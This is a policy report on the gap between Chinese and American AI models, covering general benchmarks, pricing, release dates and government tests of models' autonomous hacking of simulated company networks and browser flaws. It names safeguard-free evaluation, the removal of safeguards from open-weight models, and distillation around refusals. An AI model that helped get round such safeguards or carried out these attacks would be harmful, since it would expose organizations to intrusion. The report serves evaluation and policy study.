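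Trend lines gave longer gaps than bracketing on both indexes, probably for different reasons. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored far above earlier Chinese models, and their weaker scores still hold the fitted line down. On the ECI, K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*. The extra month on that index probably comes from the American line, which strong models such as Fable 5 pull upward. Bracketing ignores these models because they score well above K3.

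The two sets of trend lines also lead to opposite forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, while on the ECI they never would. Each line is based on so few models that neither forecast is very reliable beyond a year ahead.

To measure the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Mythos Preview's ECI of 161 is an estimate converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a 90% band from December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027. The trend line for Moonshot's models alone reaches it in late December 2026.

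This gap is so long partly because Mythos Preview was an unusually strong model, which puts the target above the American trend. The Chinese line also seems to rise more slowly. If K3 is on it, the line gains about 5.5 points in the eight months from K3's release to March, or 8.5 points a year, compared with 14 for the American frontier. Finally, the length of the gap depends on the start date, which scaling01 set in April. Measured from July, the time China still needed would be just under eight months. Measuring from February 24, when Anthropic's staff already had access to Mythos Preview, would add six weeks to scaling01's figure.

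### Chinese against American, open against closed

The gap between Chinese and American models can differ from the gap between open-weight and closed models, though many reports treat the two as the same. Epoch AI found that the two gaps are similar, which it attributes to nearly all leading Chinese models being open-weight while the best American ones are closed.

In August 2024, the top open-weight model on Arena was Llama 3.1 405B. It trailed the best closed model by 7 points, but it came from the American company Meta, so that gap did not measure how far China was behind. By March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 39 points and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, by 49. The best Chinese model came from ByteDance, which had not published its weights. At Arena's pace of 7.5 points a month, the 10-point difference amounts to about six weeks.

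Published figures for the US-China gap and the open-closed gap may also follow different rules. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind closed models of about three months in an October 2025 analysis and four months in one from May 2026. For the May figure, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results, recalculated every score, and counted an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, since a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Closed models led by an average of 8 ECI points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. These measures aren't comparable with the one-point margin that Epoch AI uses for the two countries, so subtracting one published gap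 from the other doesn't show how far China's closed models are ahead of its open ones.

The gap between countries' models is the relevant one for judging export controls or national power. The gap between open-weight and closed models shows how soon anyone in the world, including criminals, can download an ability that only a few companies had before. AISI compares open-weight and closed models in its hacking tests, even though the strongest open-weight model it tested was Chinese.

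According to Epoch AI, open-weight models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers can't see or train for. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for public tests, so its own estimate of the lag may be too small. The same bias would make China look closer to the United States than it is.

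## How far behind are the leading Chinese models in general ability?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were probably three to six months behind the best publicly available American models. Most careful estimates since 2023 range from three to eight months. Chinese models come closest on well-known coding and science tests and often do worse on new or unpublished ones, so much of the disagreement between evaluators comes from their choice of tests.

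### Estimates from 2023 to May 2026

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. On its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. SemiAnalysis compared models on the tests that were current in each period and found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

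CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, published its first comparison in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, and its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking became the best Chinese model that November, but CAISI found that it was only a modest improvement on V3.1.

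Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the September results by saying "American AI dominates". His department runs both CAISI and the export controls, so CAISI may not be neutral, but it isn't clear which way it would be biased. The department could cite a long gap as evidence that the controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them. CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese models. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it called Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't repeat all of CAISI's work, because it keeps one of its most important tests secret.

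There are three different estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trailed the leading US models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In its technical report, however, DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months, placing V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5.

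Developers naturally report the tests that suit them. CAISI's answer was to commit to its set of tests before it saw any results. The set still affects the answer, though. V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on three of CAISI's nine tests:

- **ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles):** 46% against 79%
- **PortBench (rewriting software):** 44% against 78%
- **CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges):** 32% against 71%

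On the other six tests, the American model was never more than seven points ahead. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and to each test within a field. Abstract reasoning and hacking had one test each, and PortBench was one of two in software. If CAISI applied its weights to these nine tests alone, the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly carried half the weight in its score, while three mathematics tests together carried a fifth. An evaluator who gave most of the weight to science and mathematics would have found a much shorter lag.

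Developers also tend to report higher scores than independent testers get on the same benchmark. SPAR (2026), a study from an AI safety research program, found an average difference of five percentage points across 194 pairs of results. The difference was about the same for American and Chinese companies, so it should mostly cancel out in a comparison between the two countries. The bias from developers choosing favorable tests may not cancel out. SPAR also found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

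Epoch AI's late-May estimate of a four-month lag compares open-weight models with closed ones and uses a generous rule for deciding when a model has caught up. The underlying scores suggest a somewhat longer lag for China. Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model in that data, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

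### GLM-5.2 and the choice of test

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. That would have put it between three weeks and two months behind Anthropic. CAISI (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Four of the tests in CAISI's full assessment show how both sides could find support. The last column divides Mythos Preview's odds of success by GLM-5.2's:

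| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | Public | 74.5% | 83.0% | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3% | 89.6% | 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Unpublished | 41.7% | 80.1% | 5.6 |

The difference on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, well within the margin of error. The test is also too easy to show how far behind a model is. Opus 4.6 from February, Opus 4.8 from May and GLM-5.2 from June all scored about 91%, so the same results could put GLM-5.2 three weeks or four months behind Anthropic. PortBench, which runs hidden checks on the rewritten programs, separates the models better. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on it, so GLM-5.2 was clearly more than four months behind on this kind of work.

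CAISI's set-up could still undervalue Chinese models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, in a compressed version that uses 8-bit numbers. It gave the models the same general-purpose agent software, which lets a model use tools in a loop, and a limited budget for each task. For PortBench the limit was a million weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

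A model that reasons at length before acting uses up this budget sooner, and a model tuned for different agent software may also lose points.

CAISI took several precautions against this. The compressed version seems to be the one Z.ai serves to its own customers. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced its published scores on two tests. For mathematics, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. Mistakes in the set-up seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on PortBench.

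The American models had one advantage because CAISI tested them with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse more requests. The extra refusals probably matter a lot for hacking and very little for science questions.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, many people concluded that the gap had closed. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also reports that the model built a compiler for GPU programs from scratch, and that the compiler ran well enough to train a small language model.

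Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months. The newsletter Interconnects called K3 "a true frontier model" based on Moonshot's release materials.

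There was good evidence that K3 was strong at coding. It led Arena's ranking for web page code, and scaling01 pointed out that it was as good as Fable 5 at writing fast low-level programs for GPUs. But 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, only three tested reasoning and knowledge, and none covered long documents or difficult mathematics. On Epoch AI's own mathematics test, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot did disclose some of K3's weaknesses, since its own results showed Fable 5 ahead on most of the 35 benchmarks.

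The idea that the gap suddenly collapsed also came from mixing two measures. Axios compared K3's rank on Arena with the eight-month lag CAISI had found for DeepSeek V4. The change was much smaller on the ECI, where Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind in April and K3 was 4.4 months behind on its release day. thezvi thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use and, after correcting for this, was roughly what one would expect from a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest American models in hacking.

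Axios had warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on stronger models, and the companies released them within a few months. By late October, K3 scored 44 on a harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### K3.1 Pro and the end of 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on October 23. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the same index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and three points behind Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46, so the gap grew from three points to 12 even though neither model had changed.

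Three tests that were new or revised in version 5 account for at least 9.5 of those 12 points:

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 points or more |

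Artificial Analysis also dropped a test of office work on which K3.1 Pro had come third. It kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which K3.1 Pro beat every other model, but gave it a weight of only 10%. No set of weights is neutral, but version 5 is probably the better guide to the frontier because it is harder and relies more on private questions.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using a separate Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress on one scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. Raschka counts from the publication of the weights, but customers could first use K3.1 Pro on October 23, when the gap was 52 days. By the same method, K3 was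 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, so by this measure K3.1 Pro brought China closer for a while.

American models improved quickly in the following weeks. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese article about the widening gap, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 12 points in late October. That is a more reliable comparison than the one Huxiu makes with January, when the gap was four points on an older version of the index.

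The gap in months grew less than the gap in points, because the leader was moving faster. The best American score rose by seven points in the six weeks to December 8, or about five points a month:

backward-looking gap ≈ 18 points ÷ 5 points a month ≈ 3.6 months

That is close to Raschka's figure of three months. The best Chinese score rose by one point in the same six weeks. Six weeks is too short for a forecast, but if Chinese models keep improving more slowly, they will need much longer than four months to reach the level of Fable 5.2. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as export controls and measures against distillation take effect.

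The gap looks very different in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance shortfall at a record-low 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In early October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Later that month, K3.1 Pro scored 21% below the leader on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. These percentages, like Stanford HAI's 2.7%, depend on the scale used.

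| Date | Evaluator | Chinese models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | The best at each date | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | US model solves over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | 4 months behind closed models |
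| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, from the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 months |
| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 months |
| December 8, 2026 | Artificial Analysis, reported by Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 | 18 points, or very roughly 3.6 months |

### Contamination or narrow training?

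Chinese models may do worse on unpublished tests because of contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions or answers were in their training data. A contaminated model can remember an answer instead of working it out. If this were the main reason for their good results, Chinese models should do well on public tests and badly on unpublished tests of the same skill.

GLM-5.2 was much further behind on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, though both test software engineering, which fits the idea that it had seen the answers to SWE-Bench Verified. But the order of the American models also changes between the two tests. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87.1% to 81.0%, and lost to it on PortBench, 60.7% to 78.0%. Fixing a fault in an existing program is not much like rewriting a whole one, so a model can be better at one of them without having seen the answers.

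Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, are a stronger hint of contamination. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives scores of 61% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for K3.1 Pro on the original exam. On the refined version, HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 rose to 68% and K3.1 Pro fell to 37%. The scores would diverge like this if K3.1 Pro had learned some of the original answers, including wrong ones that the refined version no longer accepts. But half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge, so a model that knows fewer facts would lose points there even without contamination. DeepSeek has admitted that one of its own models has this weakness.

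Contamination can't explain K3's result on AA-Briefcase, because the test is private. Models have to produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a rating of 1,543, which is 727 points above K2.6 and second only to Fable 5, at 1,574. Models can also score poorly on public tests. Moonshot ran an early version of Terminal-Bench-Science itself and reported 38.1% for K3.1 Pro, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

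The type of task seems to matter more than whether the questions are secret. K3 and K3.1 Pro do well at office work and common kinds of programming, which customers pay for and which developers can train models to do with reinforcement learning. They are weaker in research science and specialist knowledge. K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and three months later K3.1 Pro scored 67%. On a set of physics problems, the score rose only from 23% to 25%. Moonshot probably trained K3.1 Pro heavily on terminal work, which did little for its physics.

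Some critics think that Chinese and open-weight models generalize less well, meaning that they apply less of what they have learned to unfamiliar tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, wrote that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes lack what people in the industry call "big model smell". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with these models. *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, by gleech, raises the same possibility and cites Yi, a Chinese model whose score fell on fresh questions. Weak generalization and narrow training are hard to tell apart from the outside. In both cases the model has real ability, but its high scores on familiar tasks overstate how well it will do on new ones.

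### Price and token use

Most rankings compare models at their highest settings and leave out cost. In July, leaving out cost put Chinese models at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that K3 cost $0.94 per task, against $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker but cost only $0.04. CAISI found that V4 Pro was anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability.

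Prices per token can mislead because some models use far more output tokens than others to finish the same task. K3.1 Pro's token prices were half those of Opus 5.5. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model used 150 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. It cost $2.11 per task. Scaling01 argues that the usual estimates understate the American lead because they ignore this inefficiency.

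The comparison also depends on the effort setting. On version 5 of the index, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort for $10.04 a task, but only 35 at its lowest for $0.98. K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, could therefore be the better choice for someone unwilling to pay for the highest effort, if Opus were the only alternative. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27 a task.

By December, American models near the top of the ranking were also cheaper than Chinese ones. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

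## How large is the gap in hacking ability?

The best Chinese open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best American models at hacking, which is similar to the general gap or slightly longer. In 2025 the lag was usually six to ten months. The two countries' scores are often much further apart on hacking tests than on general tests, because American models improved at hacking so fast in 2026 that a lag of a few months led to a large difference in scores.

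### Why governments test it separately

A model that can break into a company's network on its own gives that ability to whoever controls it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models.

People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can avoid the kinds of safeguards that come with closed models. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk.

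The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore the time defenders have to make repairs before anyone can download a similar model without such safeguards. AISI's published results on this gap are also informative about China, because the leading open-weight models it tested in 2026 were all Chinese. The results don't cover China's closed models or anything its developers haven't released.

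### AISI's estimate of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws in software or analyzing a program without its source code. Eighteen are set at the level of people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at the level of apprentices, 19 at that of practitioners and eight at that of experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

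The other test uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
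| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4 Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best American models at hacking even when new.

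AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. More than 60% of the narrow tasks are at the two easier levels, and the eight expert tasks are too few to separate the strongest models well. But GLM-5.2 kept up with the four-month-old American models at all four levels, so the easy tasks don't explain its result.

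The earlier figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI doesn't name those models, and some may have been American, so the narrowing of the gap is better evidence about open-weight models in general than about Chinese models.

The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus attempt cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro attempts, though extra attempts don't help much if the model always gets stuck at the same point.

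### Kimi K3 in July 2026

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were released. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning partial credit for intermediate stages. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

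| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

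As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with safeguards off. K3 ran with its own safeguards on but still attempted all of the work. The gap between what ordinary customers can get from the two countries' models is therefore smaller than the gap in the table. A criminal whom GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to help may get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

The institutes didn't convert K3's result into months, but AISI's other tests allow a rough estimate. On The Last Ones, K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had matched Opus 4.5, a model nearly eight months older than K3. K3 finished less often than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced three months before K3. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two.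 K3 was thus probably between three and eight months behind. With ten attempts each, though, the difference between K3's one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily be luck.

### Moonshot's filtering and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Its stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

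| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro still gained 48 points over K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without filtering. By Moonshot's count, the company achieved its aim, because DeepSeek's open-weight model was already slightly better than the filtered version but would have been worse than the unfiltered one.

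The filtering probably did so little partly because much of hacking is ordinary programming and persistence, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. The filtering could also have come too late to remove what K3 had learned in pre-training. Because the weights are public, others can train the model further on the material Moonshot left out.

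AISI tested the filtered version on three new simulated networks, which have better security than The Last Ones. It compared the model with Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026, again with the American model's safeguards off. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
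| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while open-weight models have become more capable. The estimate is imprecise, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65%, and for two in ten the range is 3 to 56%. AISI acknowledges it can't rule out modest differences between the two models. It also didn't test K3.1 Pro at developing exploits, the skill on which K3 did so badly in July.

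AISI put the cost of a successful K3.1 Pro run at about $42, not counting failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on the advanced version. Both figures are still very small compared with an expert's wages.

By then, the best American models were more capable. AISI designed Zero Energy without a planted way in, and a security review had found no known route to compromise. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released before K3.1 Pro, also succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. Those caveats matter for judging the danger to real companies, but they are unlikely to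 explain the whole difference between 12 successes in 12 attempts and none.

### Why the hacking gap can differ from the general one

A country's models can be nearly level in general knowledge and far apart in hacking. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025, are an example:

| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 89.8% | 89.3% | 1.1 |
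| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0% | 56.2% | 1.3 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6% | 50.5% | 1.9 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 4.2 |

Some of this gap reflects GPT-5's particular strength in hacking competitions, since Anthropic's Opus 4 scored only 46.9% on Cybench. But on CVE-Bench, both American models were well ahead of the Chinese one.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's similar weakness. The White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and office work but hardly any advanced hacking. A model trained on them would learn advanced hacking much less well than the other two. This is a reasonable guess, but the institutes'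 test wasn't designed to check it, and K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had not trained it much on security work.

K3.1 Pro improved greatly in three months, even after the filtering, which shows that the weakness is temporary, whatever caused it. Developers can often check automatically whether an attack in a test environment worked, so they can improve a model by reinforcement learning without a stronger model to copy. American safeguards may keep hacking answers out of distilled data, but that probably delays Chinese developers by months at most.

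Token limits in the tests can also widen the gap. Models do better with more tokens, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that performance was still improving at 100 million. Fixed limits therefore hold back Moonshot's models, which reason at great length. AISI doubled the limit to 200 million for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and for Mythos 5, which may have helped K3.1 Pro. The limits seem to matter less on the narrow tasks. The Chinese models still matched the same American ones when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96.

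AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, such as adapting its software to them, and thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models for this reason. A determined attacker might make that effort.

The gap between the two countries is harder to judge because Chinese companies sometimes filter or delay the models they publish. Moonshot built a version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it published, so the public weights understate what the company can do. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the security risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Testing downloadable models is a good way to estimate what criminals can get, but a poorer way to estimate what the Chinese government could obtain from its own companies.

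### How much time defenders get

The defenders' head start on Mythos Preview lasted about seven months at most. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, along with an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, but it was a closed model with safeguards. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks. By then, anyone could probably download a model that was close to Mythos Preview in its ability to attack networks.

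Software makers used some of that time to fix flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and companies have to check that it won't break anything. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

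Skeptics note that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. That is a fair argument against treating benchmark scores as forecasts of attacks, but it applies less to open-weight models, because OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-5.5. In early November, officials had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

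The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. GPT-6 Astra was already available in September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, counting from then, an open-weight model could break into Zero Energy between January and April. Tighter limits on chips and distillation could delay this. In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro largely repeated them within seven months.

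## What do release dates show about who is ahead?

Release dates show which country's customers have the better model. They probably understate the American lead by a few weeks to three months, because the leading American companies now use their strongest models internally before selling them. Chinese companies also wait, but outsiders know much less about how long.

### Five dates for one model

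A developer finishes training a model, lets its own staff use it, sometimes gives it to selected partners, opens it to all customers and, if the model is open-weight, publishes the weights. Public comparisons mostly use the dates of the later steps, because developers seldom reveal when the earlier ones happened.

The right date to compare depends on the question. For AI research, it is the date the developer starts using the model internally, because the model can then help build its successor. For cyber defense, it is the date of restricted release, when defenders get access before hackers do. For customers, it is the date of general release, and for anyone who wants to run the model without the developer's permission, it is the date the weights are published.

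Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented example. According to Mythos Preview's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic's staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage internal systems, its first such review. On April 7 it announced the model and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work only, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Their system card describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a newer model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. Fable 5's measured ability is about the same as Mythos Preview's. scaling01 gives ECI scores of 160 for Fable 5 and an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview.

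A rival's lag behind this level of ability depends heavily on the starting date. Scaling01's trend line for Moonshot's models reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, which gives three possible lags:

| Starting date | Event | Moonshot's lag |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview | 302 days (9.9 months) |
| April 7 | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | 260 days (8.5 months) |
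| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5 | 197 days (6.5 months) |

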